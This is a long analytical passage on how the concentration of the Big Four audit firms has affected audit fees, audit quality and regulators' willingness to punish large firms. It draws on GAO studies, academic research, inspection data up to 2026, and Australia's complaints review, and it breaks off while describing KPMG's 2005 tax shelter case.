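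### A market with price competition alone

GAO simulated a merger using a bidding model in which clients care only about price. Even so, the model's estimate of the Big Four's share of companies was close to their actual share.

GAO also ran the model with different switching costs. The table shows market shares by the logarithm of client assets, so the Big Four's total is higher than their 62.2% share of companies.

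| Firm | Actual share, 2002 | Model, free switching | Model, 10% switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 19.0% | 22.4% | 19.0% |
| EY | 19.7% | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Deloitte | 14.9% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| KPMG | 14.4% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Big Four | 68.0% | 70.2% | 70.3% |

With free switching, the model misses each firm's share by three to seven points, but the errors largely cancel out, so their combined share is about right. With a 10% switching cost, three of the four shares match exactly, because the model starts with companies at their real auditors and those three firms' clients have too little reason to move. At a switching cost of 20% or more, none of the Big Four's shares changes. Companies and audit firms expected a change of auditor to cost more than 30% extra in the first year, although a company that stayed with its new auditor could spread that cost over many years.

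Even a close fit would not be evidence of what companies paid, because the model contains no actual fees and its bidding rule builds in competitive pricing.

### The rise in fees from 2000 to 2006

For its 2008 study, GAO collected the fees that companies had disclosed to the SEC. The figures below are adjusted for inflation and include fees for audit-related work.

| Year | Average fee | Change in average | Median fee as a share of client's assets |
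|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $651,000 | | 0.07% |
| 2001 | $707,000 | +9% | 0.09% |
| 2002 | $931,000 | +32% | 0.14% |
| 2003 | $1,016,000 | +9% | 0.19% |
| 2004 | $1,431,000 | +41% | 0.27% |
| 2005 | $1,559,000 | +9% | 0.31% |
| 2006 | $1,711,000 | +10% | 0.29% |

Average fees jumped in 2002 and again, by more, in 2004, when internal control audits began. Andersen collapsed in 2002, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also passed that July, and auditors had become more cautious after Enron. The SEC had also changed how companies classified their fees, and GAO's sample grew from about 6,500 companies in 2001 to almost 8,800 in 2002. The averages alone are not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

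Comparing large and small companies is more helpful. Between 2000 and 2006, the median fee as a share of assets rose by 334% for companies with less than $100 million in revenue and by 190% for those with more than $1 billion. If market power had been the main cause, fees should have risen most at large companies, which depended on the Big Four. Among the smaller companies, concentration, measured by the HHI, fell from 1,400 in 2002 to about 800 in 2006, a level that the merger guidelines then in force treated as unconcentrated.

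Internal control audits cannot fully explain the rise in fees at small companies either, because most small companies did not yet need such an audit. But they still hired auditors, whose pay had risen because large companies needed many more hours of audit work. New accounting standards and PCAOB inspections also raised the cost of small audits.

Among companies of all sizes whose fees had risen, 85% told GAO that the audit team had worked more hours, and 76% mentioned higher hourly rates. Justice Department officials suggested that fees also rose because the law had barred firms from selling many consulting services to audit clients, which left firms with less reason to offer cheap audits to win that business. Fees could then rise to cover the cost of the audit even if competition had not changed.

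### GAO's model of audit fees

GAO tried to separate these causes with a statistical model of the fees paid by more than 12,000 companies between 2000 and 2006. It calculated an HHI for the auditors of each industry in each year and tested whether companies in more concentrated industries paid more. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(fee) = company effect + year effect + b × ln(HHI) + other factors

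The company effect, a separate constant for each company, removes anything about the company that stays the same over time, such as a complicated structure that makes its audit expensive. The year effect removes changes that affect all companies in the same year. The other factors include the company's assets, losses, restated accounts, late filings and whether it had an internal control audit. Because fees and the HHI are both in logarithms, b is approximately the percentage change in fees when the HHI rises by 1%.

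Across all companies, GAO found no statistically significant link between concentration and audit fees. It ran about 100 versions of its fee model. When it allowed the effect to differ for companies with more than $250 million in assets, a 10% increase in concentration, measured by the HHI, went with fees about 0.5% higher. Andersen's collapse raised the HHI by about 18%, so by this estimate it raised large companies' fees by less than 1%. Having an internal control audit raised them by about 45%.

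The median fee for companies with over $1 billion in revenue was about $3.2 million in 2006. A 0.9% increase would account for about $28,000 of that, and the internal control audit would account for almost $1 million if the 45% increase applied to these companies. Even the 0.9% increase is doubtful, because it disappeared when GAO ran the model only on large companies.

The model's year effects absorb any fee increase that all companies shared, including any caused by Andersen's collapse, which reduced the number of large firms for every industry at once. The estimate of b therefore comes from differences between industries in how much concentration rose. If the remaining four firms had each raised their fees by 5% everywhere in 2002, that increase would have been included in the year effect, together with the effects of Enron and the new law.

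Industries may also be the wrong markets to compare. A multinational can hire any of the Big Four that has the right staff, and many companies operate in several industries. The model explains over 90% of the variation in fees, but mostly because large companies pay more than small ones and each company's fee resembles its fee the year before. GAO itself warned that the results did not prove the market was competitive.

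In the model, audit firms with a larger share of an industry did charge more. This could mean that they used their market power, or that clients were willing to pay for a specialist. GAO preferred the second explanation because the premium was about the same for small companies, which had many firms to choose from. It acknowledged that this reasoning works only if the market for small companies was competitive.

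### Research that found harm

Asthana and colleagues (2004) studied fees from 2000 to 2002 and found that the largest firms' fee premium over other firms had increased. They attributed this to weaker competition for multinationals after Andersen's exit. Sullivan (2007) objected that their data started too late to show whether the premium had already been growing. Sullivan examined auditor changes between 1988 and 2005 and attributed the higher fees to regulation and extra work.

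Oxera, an economics consultancy, found in 2006 that British audit firms with larger market shares charged higher fees, and interpreted this as a sign of market power. GAO criticised the study for not considering whether clients were paying for expertise. British evidence still has an advantage because Britain lost Andersen in the same year as the United States but did not require internal control audits. One of the main causes of higher American fees was therefore absent, except at British companies listed in New York.

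Eshleman and Lawson compared American cities in *Audit Market Structure and Audit Pricing* (2017) and found higher fees where the audit market was more concentrated. An industry-wide index like GAO's could miss this, since a company usually deals with a local office. But large cities have more complicated companies and higher salaries, so the comparison also depends heavily on how well it controls for these differences.

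Gerakos and Syverson's *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015) uses American companies' choices of auditor to estimate how much each company valued each firm. It estimates that losing another Big Four firm would cost that firm's clients and other companies more than $1 billion a year because they could no longer hire the auditor they preferred. Higher fees would add about half a billion dollars. These predictions depend on the paper's model of how companies choose auditors, but they suggest that a study of fees alone could miss most of the harm from having fewer firms to choose from.

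### The Competition Commission's findings in Britain

The Competition Commission, Britain's competition authority at the time, investigated the audits of FTSE 350 companies for two years and published its findings in October 2013. It surveyed finance directors and audit committee chairs, studied how individual companies chose their auditors, and examined data from the audit firms. It found that 31% of FTSE 100 companies and 20% of FTSE 250 companies had kept the same auditor for more than 20 years.

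The Commission concluded that competition was not working well and that companies were likely paying more, and getting lower quality and less innovation, than they would in a more competitive market. It attributed this mainly to companies' weak bargaining position. Companies found it hard to judge a rival firm before hiring it, and changing auditor took up a lot of their managers' time. An incumbent that knew this had less reason to offer a better price. The Commission also found that auditors competed to please managers rather than shareholders. It did not find that the Big Four were colluding.

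The Commission found harm, but of a different kind from the one GAO had tested for. It relied mainly on evidence of how companies and auditors dealt with each other, not on an estimate of how much the loss of one firm had raised fees. Clients could be in the weak bargaining position the Commission described even with six or eight large firms to choose from, if they found those firms hard to compare. This helps explain why the Commission's remedies focused on making companies invite rival bids.

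### How large an overcharge could go unnoticed

Fees rose most for the smallest companies, whose audit market became less concentrated, and the largest annual increase coincided with a new legal duty. The fee evidence is strong enough to reject the simplest explanation, that the Big Four used the market power they gained from Andersen's collapse to double their prices. GAO's estimate also makes it unlikely that differences in concentration between industries had much effect on fees.

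A modest overcharge across the whole market is much harder to rule out. The 8,559 companies in GAO's data for 2006 paid about $14.6 billion, so a 5% increase due to market power would have cost them about $700 million a year. Nobody could confidently detect a 5% increase in years when average fees rose by 32% and 41% for other reasons. Most clients would also have had little reason to look for it, because the average fee was less than a tenth of 1% of the average company's revenue.

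## What concentration did to audit quality

American companies have to disclose what they pay their auditors, but no filing shows how well the auditors did the work. A careful audit and a careless one can end in the same standard opinion, and a careless audit usually does no visible harm because most companies' accounts are already roughly right. In 2003 GAO found no research linking audit firm consolidation to audit quality, and the experts it consulted had mixed views on quality in general. Studies since then have produced conflicting results, partly because they measured quality and concentration differently.

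### How researchers measure audit quality

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, defined audit quality in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it:

quality = P(discovery) × P(report, given discovery)

An auditor who would find 80% of serious errors and report 90% of those would report 72% of all serious errors (0.8 × 0.9). Finding errors depends mainly on skill and hours, while reporting them depends on independence from the client. Nobody outside the audit can observe either probability, so researchers use indirect measures of audit quality.

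The simplest measure of audit quality is the restatement, a company's correction of published accounts that its auditor had approved. But restatements are rare, often come years late, and happen only if someone finds the error. Restatements by American companies rose after 2002, peaked in 2006, and then fell steeply. Auditors were examining internal controls for the first time in those years and found old mistakes, so the peak probably reflects better detection as much as worse accounting.

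A second stand-in, abnormal accruals, covers every company in every year. An accrual is the part of profit that does not match cash received or paid in the same period. If a company ships $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to this year's profit but to next year's cash. Managers who want a higher profit can record sales early or underestimate bad debts, and both raise accruals. Researchers therefore estimate how large a company's accruals should normally be, usually with some version of a model that Jennifer Jones published in 1991:

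accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in revenue ÷ assets) + c × (property and equipment ÷ assets) + residual

Researchers estimate a, b and c from companies in the same industry and year. The abnormal accrual is the residual, the part left unexplained by the model. A large abnormal accrual may mean that managers have manipulated profit and the auditor has let them, or only that the business is growing in an unusual way. A common refinement, performance adjustment, compares the company with others of similar profitability.

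The third proxy for audit quality is how often official inspectors find deficiencies. Inspectors can read the auditors' working papers, which academic researchers cannot, but they read only a few and do not choose them to be representative.

Daniel Aobdia compared academic measures of audit quality with inspectors' findings and the firms' own internal reviews in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019). Restatements, unlike abnormal accruals, were among the few measures that agreed with both. This is a reason to give more weight to results based on restatements, although restatements are so rare that small differences between auditors are hard to detect.

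### Why concentration could help or harm

Fewer rivals could make auditors complacent. An audit firm that does not expect to lose a client can cut hours, assign junior staff or delay investment in better methods, and a company with only two or three other firms to turn to may tolerate it. On this view, concentration lowers the probability that auditors discover misstatements.

DeAngelo's argument suggests that concentration could instead improve audit quality. An audit firm with many clients loses little if one of them leaves, but could lose many if the market learned that it had approved false accounts. A large firm should therefore be more willing to report the problems it finds. Large firms can also spread the cost of training and specialists over more audits and gain more experience of each industry. Concentration also makes auditors harder to pressure, because a finance chief who threatens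 to hire a more accommodating firm has fewer to choose from.

The two theories differ over what clients want from an auditor. Competition rewards rigour if audit committees look for it, but rewards leniency if managers in practice choose the auditor and want an easy audit. Britain's Competition Commission found in 2013 that auditors competed to please managers rather than shareholders, and more competition of that kind would do little to improve audit quality.

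Enron fits poorly with the argument that a firm's size protects its independence. Its fees of about $52 million in 2000 were less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could easily have afforded to lose it. But Enron mattered more to the Houston office and to the partners who ran the audit, whose pay and careers depended on it. Size protects independence only if the head office can overrule the people closest to the client.

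### Whether Andersen's audits were worse

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), by Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey, found no evidence that Andersen's record on client restatements differed significantly from those of the other large firms. The study covered about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001 and controlled for client size, region, industry and year. The comparison matters because if Andersen had been an unusually poor auditor, its disappearance could have raised the average quality of audits even as it reduced choice.

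The study's result undercuts the idea that the market got rid of its worst firm in 2002, but the evidence is limited. Only a small share of companies restate in any year, so a moderate difference between firms could go undetected, and counting restatements gives Enron's the same weight as a minor correction. The study also compares the five firms only while all were operating, so it cannot show how audit quality changed once there were four.

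Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007) traced which clients followed their Andersen team and examined the accounts after the forced switch. They measured performance-adjusted abnormal accruals, paying particular attention to companies with extreme values, where a stricter auditor had the most to correct. A new team with no stake in past decisions should have brought those values closer to normal, but they found no significant improvement at the companies that cut their ties with Andersen.

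One explanation is that Andersen's teams had been about as strict as their replacements, which would be consistent with Eisenberg and Macey. Another is that all auditors, including the former Andersen teams at their new firms, became more cautious in 2002, which may have left little difference to detect. Most companies in both groups had moved to one of the Big Four. The study compares familiar audit teams with unfamiliar ones, and the number of large firms was the same for both, so it does not measure the effect of concentration.

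### Concentration in cities and countries

Andersen's collapse left every company in the country with the same four large firms, so later researchers looked for places where concentration differed. *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2012) compares American metropolitan areas in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In cities with more concentrated audit markets, companies were more likely to use abnormal accruals that raised their profit to meet or just beat stock analysts' forecasts, a target that managers are under heavy pressure to reach. The paper concludes that auditors in those cities tolerated more manipulation, which supports the complacency theory.

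Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* They also compared American metropolitan areas, but they measured audit quality by restatements and found them more likely where auditors faced more competition. That fits the view that clients with plenty of choice can find an auditor who will agree with them.

The two studies can both be right about their own measure. An auditor in a concentrated city might let a client stretch an estimate to reach a forecast and still catch the outright errors that lead to restatements. Highly concentrated audit markets also tend to be in smaller cities, where the Big Four have smaller offices, and *Big 4 Office Size and Audit Quality* (Francis and Yu, 2009) found that larger offices did better audits. Some of the apparent effect of concentration in both studies may therefore come from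 office size.

Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, compared 42 countries and separated the share of listed companies that the Big Four audit together from how evenly the four divide that share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of squared market shares, combines the two. If each of the four holds 24% of a market and tiny firms hold the rest, the HHI is about 4 × 24², or 2,304. If the four hold 45%, 15%, 5% and 5%, and tiny firms again hold the rest, the HHI is about 2,300, although the Big Four's combined share is 70% instead of 96%.

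In countries where the Big Four audited more of the market, earnings were of higher quality, both at their own clients and at other firms' clients. In countries where one or two of the four dominated the others, the Big Four's clients had lower-quality earnings than in countries where the four had similar shares. Andersen's exit in 2002 raised the Big Four's joint share of the American market, which they then divided fairly evenly, with between 18% and 34% each by clients' sales. If the United States followed the international pattern, that change should not have done much damage to quality.

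The inference is limited because countries differ in much more than their audit markets. Strict courts and active investors may both attract the Big Four and make companies report more honestly, and statistical controls for these differences are never complete. The same four networks were also near the top of the market in all 42 countries, so the study could not test the effect of adding a fifth.

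### How inspectors choose audits

Regulators' inspections avoid the guesswork of accrual models, but because of how regulators select audits to inspect, the results can't be treated as failure rates for all audits, as newspapers often do.

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that, at firms the American regulator inspects every year, between 74% and 78% of the audits selected from 2022 to 2024 were chosen for risk, based on factors such as the client's industry, its market value and earlier inspection findings. In 2024 inspectors favoured regional banks, companies that had made acquisitions and holders of commercial property debt or digital assets. They picked another 16% to 21% mostly at random, so that firms could not predict the selection, and a special team chose the remaining 5% or so to study a current topic. Firms have no say in the selection, but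 for a time in the mid-2010s KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits due for inspection, with help from people it had hired from the PCAOB.

Inspectors then choose parts of each audit, such as revenue or the valuation of loans, read the working papers and interview the team. If they still see a problem after discussing it, they put it in writing and the firm can reply. The most serious cases, in which the firm signed its opinion on the accounts or on internal controls without enough evidence, go into Part I.A of the firm's public report. This does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The firm often does the missing work afterwards, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover an error.

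The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. Risk-based selection should push it above the rate for all audits, and in 2024 it apparently did, with about 37% of the risk-based picks expected in Part I.A against 19% of the random ones. In 2023, however, the figures were 40% and 39%, so risk-based selection found hardly more deficient audits than random selection. Inspectors also see only part of each audit and will miss problems in the rest, which biases the rate downward. The PCAOB's *Non U.S. Firms Inspection Data* warns that the selected audits are not a representative sample of a firm's work.

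Even the randomly selected audits do not give a national rate. They probably number no more than about 100 and come only from firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Unless inspectors selected audits from each firm in proportion to its number of clients, firms with few clients would also count for too much.

Britain's FRC also selects audits mainly by risk, focusing on large listed companies and sectors under strain, and reviews parts of each. It grades each audit on a four-step scale from good to significant improvements required, and reports the share in the top two grades. At the largest firms, that share rose from 67% in the 2019/20 inspections to 77% in 2022/23. The share below those grades is not comparable with an American deficiency rate, because the FRC grades the whole review, while Part I.A records whether the evidence fell short on a particular opinion.

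Some regulators review too few audits for a percentage to be meaningful. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025) reviewed ten audit files at eight firms in the year to June 2025. It planned to review 25 the following year, some of them chosen at random.

### Inspection results up to 2026

The table gives American deficiency rates for the last three inspection years. Each year's inspections mainly cover the previous financial year's accounts. The 2025 figures for firm groups come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and those for individual firms come from Ho and Flook.

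| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| US firms inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the six networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
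| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

In each of the three years, the Big Four had a lower rate than every group of smaller firms. This supports the theory that size brings expertise. The usual bias may even understate the gap, because most Big Four clients also need an opinion on internal controls, which gives the auditor a second way to fail. But small firms have clients with weaker records and fewer accounting staff, which are harder to audit well. Some of the worst cases were in the unconcentrated part of the market. The group of other annually inspected firms included B F Borgers until 2024, when the SEC shut the firm down over sham audits.

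A single firm's deficiency rate can swing widely. PwC's fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, then rose to 3.6% (two of 56 audits) in 2021, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*. The PCAOB (2026) listed three of 64 audits in Part I.A of its report on Deloitte's 2025 inspection. Even if those 64 had been a random sample, Deloitte's actual rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

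The fall in 2025 was too broad to be an accident of small numbers. The Big Four's rate dropped by more than half in a year. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's corporate law site, CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculated that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17% rather than the actual 8%. It objected that the PCAOB had published the results in August without explaining them. PCAOB staff had credited the 2024 results to more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision. When the staff published their update on 2025 in October 2026, the PCAOB's chairman said they were still working to identify the causes.

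Better auditing may be the main reason the rate of Part I.A findings fell. Inspectors may also have become less strict, or the PCAOB may have raised the threshold for including a finding in Part I.A. The board's leadership changed during the inspections and again before it published the reports, so the question is fair, but nobody has produced evidence that standards loosened. A general loosening would be expected to lower the rate everywhere, but the rate rose slightly at foreign members of the large networks.

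Results from other countries do not show the American improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys its members each year about inspections of the six largest networks (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reported that the share of audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 34% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The American rate for the same networks fell from 26% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Regulators define findings differently, so the direction of each series is more informative than its level.

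In Britain, the FRC's annual review of July 2026 found that audit quality was still improving but uneven, and that larger and smaller firms differed clearly in how much they had invested in quality systems. Dean Beale, who runs the Centre for Public Interest Audit, said smaller firms had to deliver good audits consistently if companies were to have more choice (Umesh, 2026, *FRC’s latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*). Based on the inspection evidence, a large company that leaves the Big Four today takes on a somewhat higher risk of a deficient audit.

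The audit profession prefers to cite restatements. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the industry's own policy body, the Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. That is reassuring about the accounts, but restatements are a poor measure of audit quality. Skipping a necessary test at an honest company will not cause a restatement, but the same omission could leave a dishonest company's misstatements undetected.

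None of these series is much evidence about the effect of concentration. The Big Four's share of large audits barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while their deficiency rate fell by two-thirds, so the number of firms did not drive the decline.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to end the profession's self-regulation. In 2025 the board came close to losing its independence. A bill would have abolished it, but the provision did not become law, and the SEC approved its budget. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, along with three other new members, leaving George Botic as the only member from the previous board. Logothetis had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there.

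Enforcement against auditors had already fallen. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counted 39 actions by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, while penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million. The PCAOB brought 37 of the 39 actions, 84% of them before Williams resigned. It also inspected 143 firms, down from 171 the year before, although the number of audits it reviewed fell only slightly, to 780. In *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, Ellis (2026) called the PCAOB a "defanged" watchdog whose budget had shrunk under deregulatory pressure.

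The new PCAOB board wants to change the purpose of its inspections. In April 2026, Logothetis told an advisory group that this was his first priority, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He proposed using the firms' own assessments to find risky clients, and said the PCAOB might inspect more audits as a result. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported that by August the board planned to focus more on firms' systems of quality control than on deficiencies in single audits. The board has delayed QC 1000, the standard that would govern those systems, and Logothetis asked staff to seek comments on which of its requirements were unnecessary.

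A focus on systems could catch a weakness affecting hundreds of audits that an inspection of 64 files might miss. But a firm can have good procedures and still do poor work on a particular audit, as Beale said of the British results. If the PCAOB publishes fewer findings on individual audits, outsiders will also lose the one series that lets them compare firms over time. During the board's public consultation on its strategy in spring 2026, Botic invited views on whether a formal definition of audit quality, which the PCAOB had gone more than twenty years without, could serve as a benchmark for judging audits, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

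In November 2026 the PCAOB was still operating as a separate body. That month its *All Auditor Updates* listed a proposed change to an auditing standard and notices to 97 registered firms that they were delinquent and faced removal from the register.

### The Australian complaints review

An inspector reading the working papers can see that auditors left out a test, but may not recognise a test they made up. Staff complaints can reveal the fabrication. In July 2026, after a whistleblower accused KPMG's Australian firm of using audit clients' confidential information to win other work, ASIC ordered the Big Four to hand over their internal records of complaints since July 2023.

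The four firms recorded 3,215 internal complaints in the three years. ASIC examined 558 that related to audit and published its results on 25 November. It found that 35 of these complaints, about 6%, raised questions about the conduct of a statutory audit or the misuse of audit clients' information (The Straits Times, *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms*, 2026). The most common concern was audit work that staff had falsified, documented inaccurately or recorded without enough evidence. Some complainants alleged that superiors had told them to ignore or conceal problems. Others described the sharing of confidential client information, including during a tender for an audit.

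ASIC criticised the firms for treating several of these cases as workplace disputes rather than as doubts about an audit. It said most of the firms were slow and legalistic at first, withholding or blacking out documents and missing deadlines. Head Topics' *ASIC Finds 35 Serious Misconduct Allegations at Big Four Audit Firms*, a news aggregator's summary, adds that the firms did not seem to have checked whether a problem in one audit had recurred in others. ASIC was considering enforcement in some cases, while the government weighed wider reforms, including breaking up the firms.

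ASIC thinks the 35 suspected cases deserve attention, but it has not proved them all. The count may be too low, since it includes only what employees chose to report. Head Topics mentions claims of retaliation against people who spoke up, which would discourage others. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many audits the firms did in those years.

Even if every allegation proves true, the review cannot show that concentration was the cause. ASIC did not collect complaints from smaller firms, so there is no way to tell whether their staff falsify less. There is also no earlier figure from when Australia had more large firms. The deadline pressure that auditors face everywhere could also explain the problem, as could a gap in Australian law. The Big Four there are partnerships, and ASIC's powers cover only individual company auditors, not the firms.

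The allegations against KPMG also weaken the idea that audit firms were complacent and faced no rivalry. Its partners were accused of breaching client confidentiality to win business from competitors. Macquarie Group, one of Australia's largest financial companies, was among the clients that then reportedly left KPMG, so a firm with only three large rivals could still lose valuable work over its conduct.

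## “Too few to fail” and the punishment of large audit firms

Any authority that punishes one of the Big Four, as ASIC may do over the Australian complaints, has to consider whether the firm will survive. Andersen did not survive its indictment, although the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction.

### The moral hazard argument

In its 2003 study, GAO asked regulators and prosecutors to balance two dangers. Punishing a whole firm for the acts of a few partners could reduce the Big Four to three, but if authorities always spared the firm, the Big Four might believe they were "too few to fail". Economists call the second danger moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the losses. GAO suggested that authorities hold individual partners and employees accountable where appropriate, and consider how a sanction would affect the audit market before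 choosing it.

According to the "too few to fail" argument, authorities hesitate to impose a penalty that might close a large audit firm because losing another one would be costly for companies and investors. On this view, firms notice the hesitation, and a firm that expects to survive any penalty will accept some risks that it would refuse if it thought it could be closed.

For a firm that cares only about money, a questionable service is worth selling if:

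gain > probability of punishment × size of penalty

Suppose a service would earn an audit firm $100 million and carries a 5% chance of punishment. If the punishment is closure, which would cost the partners a business worth $4 billion, the expected loss is $200 million and they should refuse. If they expect at most a $500 million fine, the expected loss is only $25 million and the service looks profitable. The fine would have to reach $2 billion to remove the profit, and a fine that large might close the firm anyway.

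The calculation treats the firm as a single person, but a partner who sells the service may collect the rewards for years and retire before investigators arrive. Even a believable threat to close the firm may not deter that partner. Andersen's staff shredded documents when there were still five large firms and nobody had much reason to think the authorities would spare one of them.

Audit firms also differ from large banks, for which the idea of "too big to fail" was developed. A government can rescue a bank by lending it money or guaranteeing its deposits, but it can't easily stop an audit firm's clients from leaving. The risk of losing clients therefore limits the moral hazard, but this limit weakens as the number of firms falls, because unhappy clients have fewer places to go.

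### From four firms to three

A market split equally among four firms has an HHI of 2,500, and one split equally among three has an HHI of 3,333. The loss of one firm would therefore raise the HHI by 833 points, more than eight times the increase that makes a merger in a highly concentrated market presumptively illegal under current American guidelines.

GAO made a more realistic estimate in 2008. It removed the smallest Big Four firm from its 2006 data and reassigned that firm's clients to other firms in the same proportions as Andersen's clients had moved. The HHI, measured by audit fees, rose from 2,300 to about 3,000, with the greatest increase among large companies.

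GAO's market shares allow a check on this result. PwC had 30.3% of audit fees, EY 23.5%, Deloitte 21.2% and KPMG 19.4%. If the other three had divided KPMG's share in proportion to their size, they would have held about 38%, 30% and 27%, for an HHI of about 3,040. The index stays below 3,333 because smaller firms collected nearly 6% of the fees.

A large firm could disappear if state boards revoked its licences, a criminal conviction barred it from auditing public companies, mismanagement bankrupted it, or a court awarded more in damages than the firm could pay. GAO found that audit firms might have paid at least ten settlements or awards of $100 million or more since 1998. A merger is less likely, because the Justice Department objected to one that EY and KPMG proposed in 1997, when there were six large firms.

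The HHI does not show how conflicts of interest would affect a company's choice of auditor. The table is for a company that wants to replace its Big Four auditor and will use only another Big Four firm. A firm is conflicted if independence rules bar it from the audit.

| Conflicted firms, besides the current auditor | Candidates with four large firms | Candidates with three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
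| One | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |

With only three large firms, a company with one conflict would have just one candidate to replace its auditor, like the oil company in GAO's hypothetical example. A company with two conflicts would have to keep its auditor, end one of the conflicting contracts or try a smaller firm. Ending a contract may not make a firm eligible immediately, because an auditor has to be independent for the whole period that the accounts cover.

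Clients of the failed firm would have up to three firms to choose from, but they would all need a new auditor at the same time, so the failed firm's staff would have to move too. In *Statement of Jeffrey C. Steinhoff* (2007), a GAO official gave the firms' American headcounts to a US Treasury advisory committee on the audit profession. KPMG had 14,038 professional staff and the other three had 65,569 combined. If the three had taken on all of KPMG's work without its staff, each of their employees would have had about a fifth more to do.

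GAO also expected a failure to affect companies that had never used the failed firm. The remaining firms might resign from small audits to make room for large ones, as they seem to have done after 2002, and these small companies would also have to pay to change auditors. Late audits would temporarily leave investors without reliable accounts.

In 2003, GAO described another risk of concentration within an industry. If one firm audits most of an industry, its interpretation of a difficult accounting rule can become the industry's usual practice. If an outside authority later rejects that interpretation, the firm and many of its clients could face lawsuits at the same time. The firm would then be most likely to fail when its clients most needed a new auditor.

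### The yearly cost to clients

Gerakos and Syverson estimated what companies would lose without one of the Big Four by treating the four firms as different products and removing one from the list.

The measured loss is a loss of consumer surplus, the difference between what an audit is worth to a company and what the company pays. Suppose a company would pay up to $3 million for an audit by KPMG and up to $2.6 million for one by Deloitte, and each would charge $2 million. The company hires KPMG and has a surplus of $1 million. If KPMG closes, the company hires Deloitte and its surplus falls to $600,000. The $400,000 loss does not appear in the audit fee, which is unchanged.

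The two economists inferred these values from companies' choices of auditor. If companies of a certain kind often hire KPMG although a rival charges less, KPMG must offer them something worth the difference. In the simplest model of this type, with equally attractive firms, the loss to each company from going from four firms to three is:

loss = ln(4 ÷ 3) ÷ α

Here α measures how strongly companies respond to a higher fee. If α is large, a small difference in fees makes many companies change auditor, so the firms are close substitutes and losing one does little harm. Because real companies value the four firms differently, most of the loss falls on those that had good reasons for choosing the firm that closed.

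In a 2013 working paper version of the study, Gerakos and Syverson put the loss of surplus at $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, which they called conservative. Weaker competition would raise audit fees by another $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion. Public companies paid $11 billion in audit fees in 2010, so the combined loss would equal 14% to 21% of a year's fees. The paper estimated that mandatory auditor rotation every ten years would cause a larger loss, of $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year.

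In Chicago Booth's *What would happen if big four became big three*, a summary by Syverson's university, the loss of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion falls on clients of the firm that closed. If those clients pay about a quarter of all audit fees, their loss would equal roughly half of what they spend on audits. That is a lot for a legally required service that many finance chiefs regard as similar at all four firms. The estimate depends on how much of a company's loyalty to its auditor comes from a real preference. Companies also stay because switching is expensive, and a model that counted switching costs as preference would overstate the permanent loss.

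The fee increase of $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion is about 3% to 5% of total fees. By comparison, GAO's fee model would imply an increase of a little over 1% at large companies if the index rose from 2,300 to 3,000, though that may be too low because the model could miss a rise across all industries.

Neither estimate includes investors' losses from late or worse audits. Even so, $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion a year is large compared with any fine an audit firm has paid, which helps explain why prosecutors might hesitate.

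### KPMG's deferred prosecution agreement

The clearest test of that hesitation came in August 2005, when KPMG admitted to a fraud that generated at least $11 billion in phony losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). The firm had sold tax shelters, which create losses on paper to cancel out taxable income, to wealthy people who each needed at least $10 million or $20 million in losses. Some of the losses came from sham loans, and at least one bank never provided the money it had supposedly lent.

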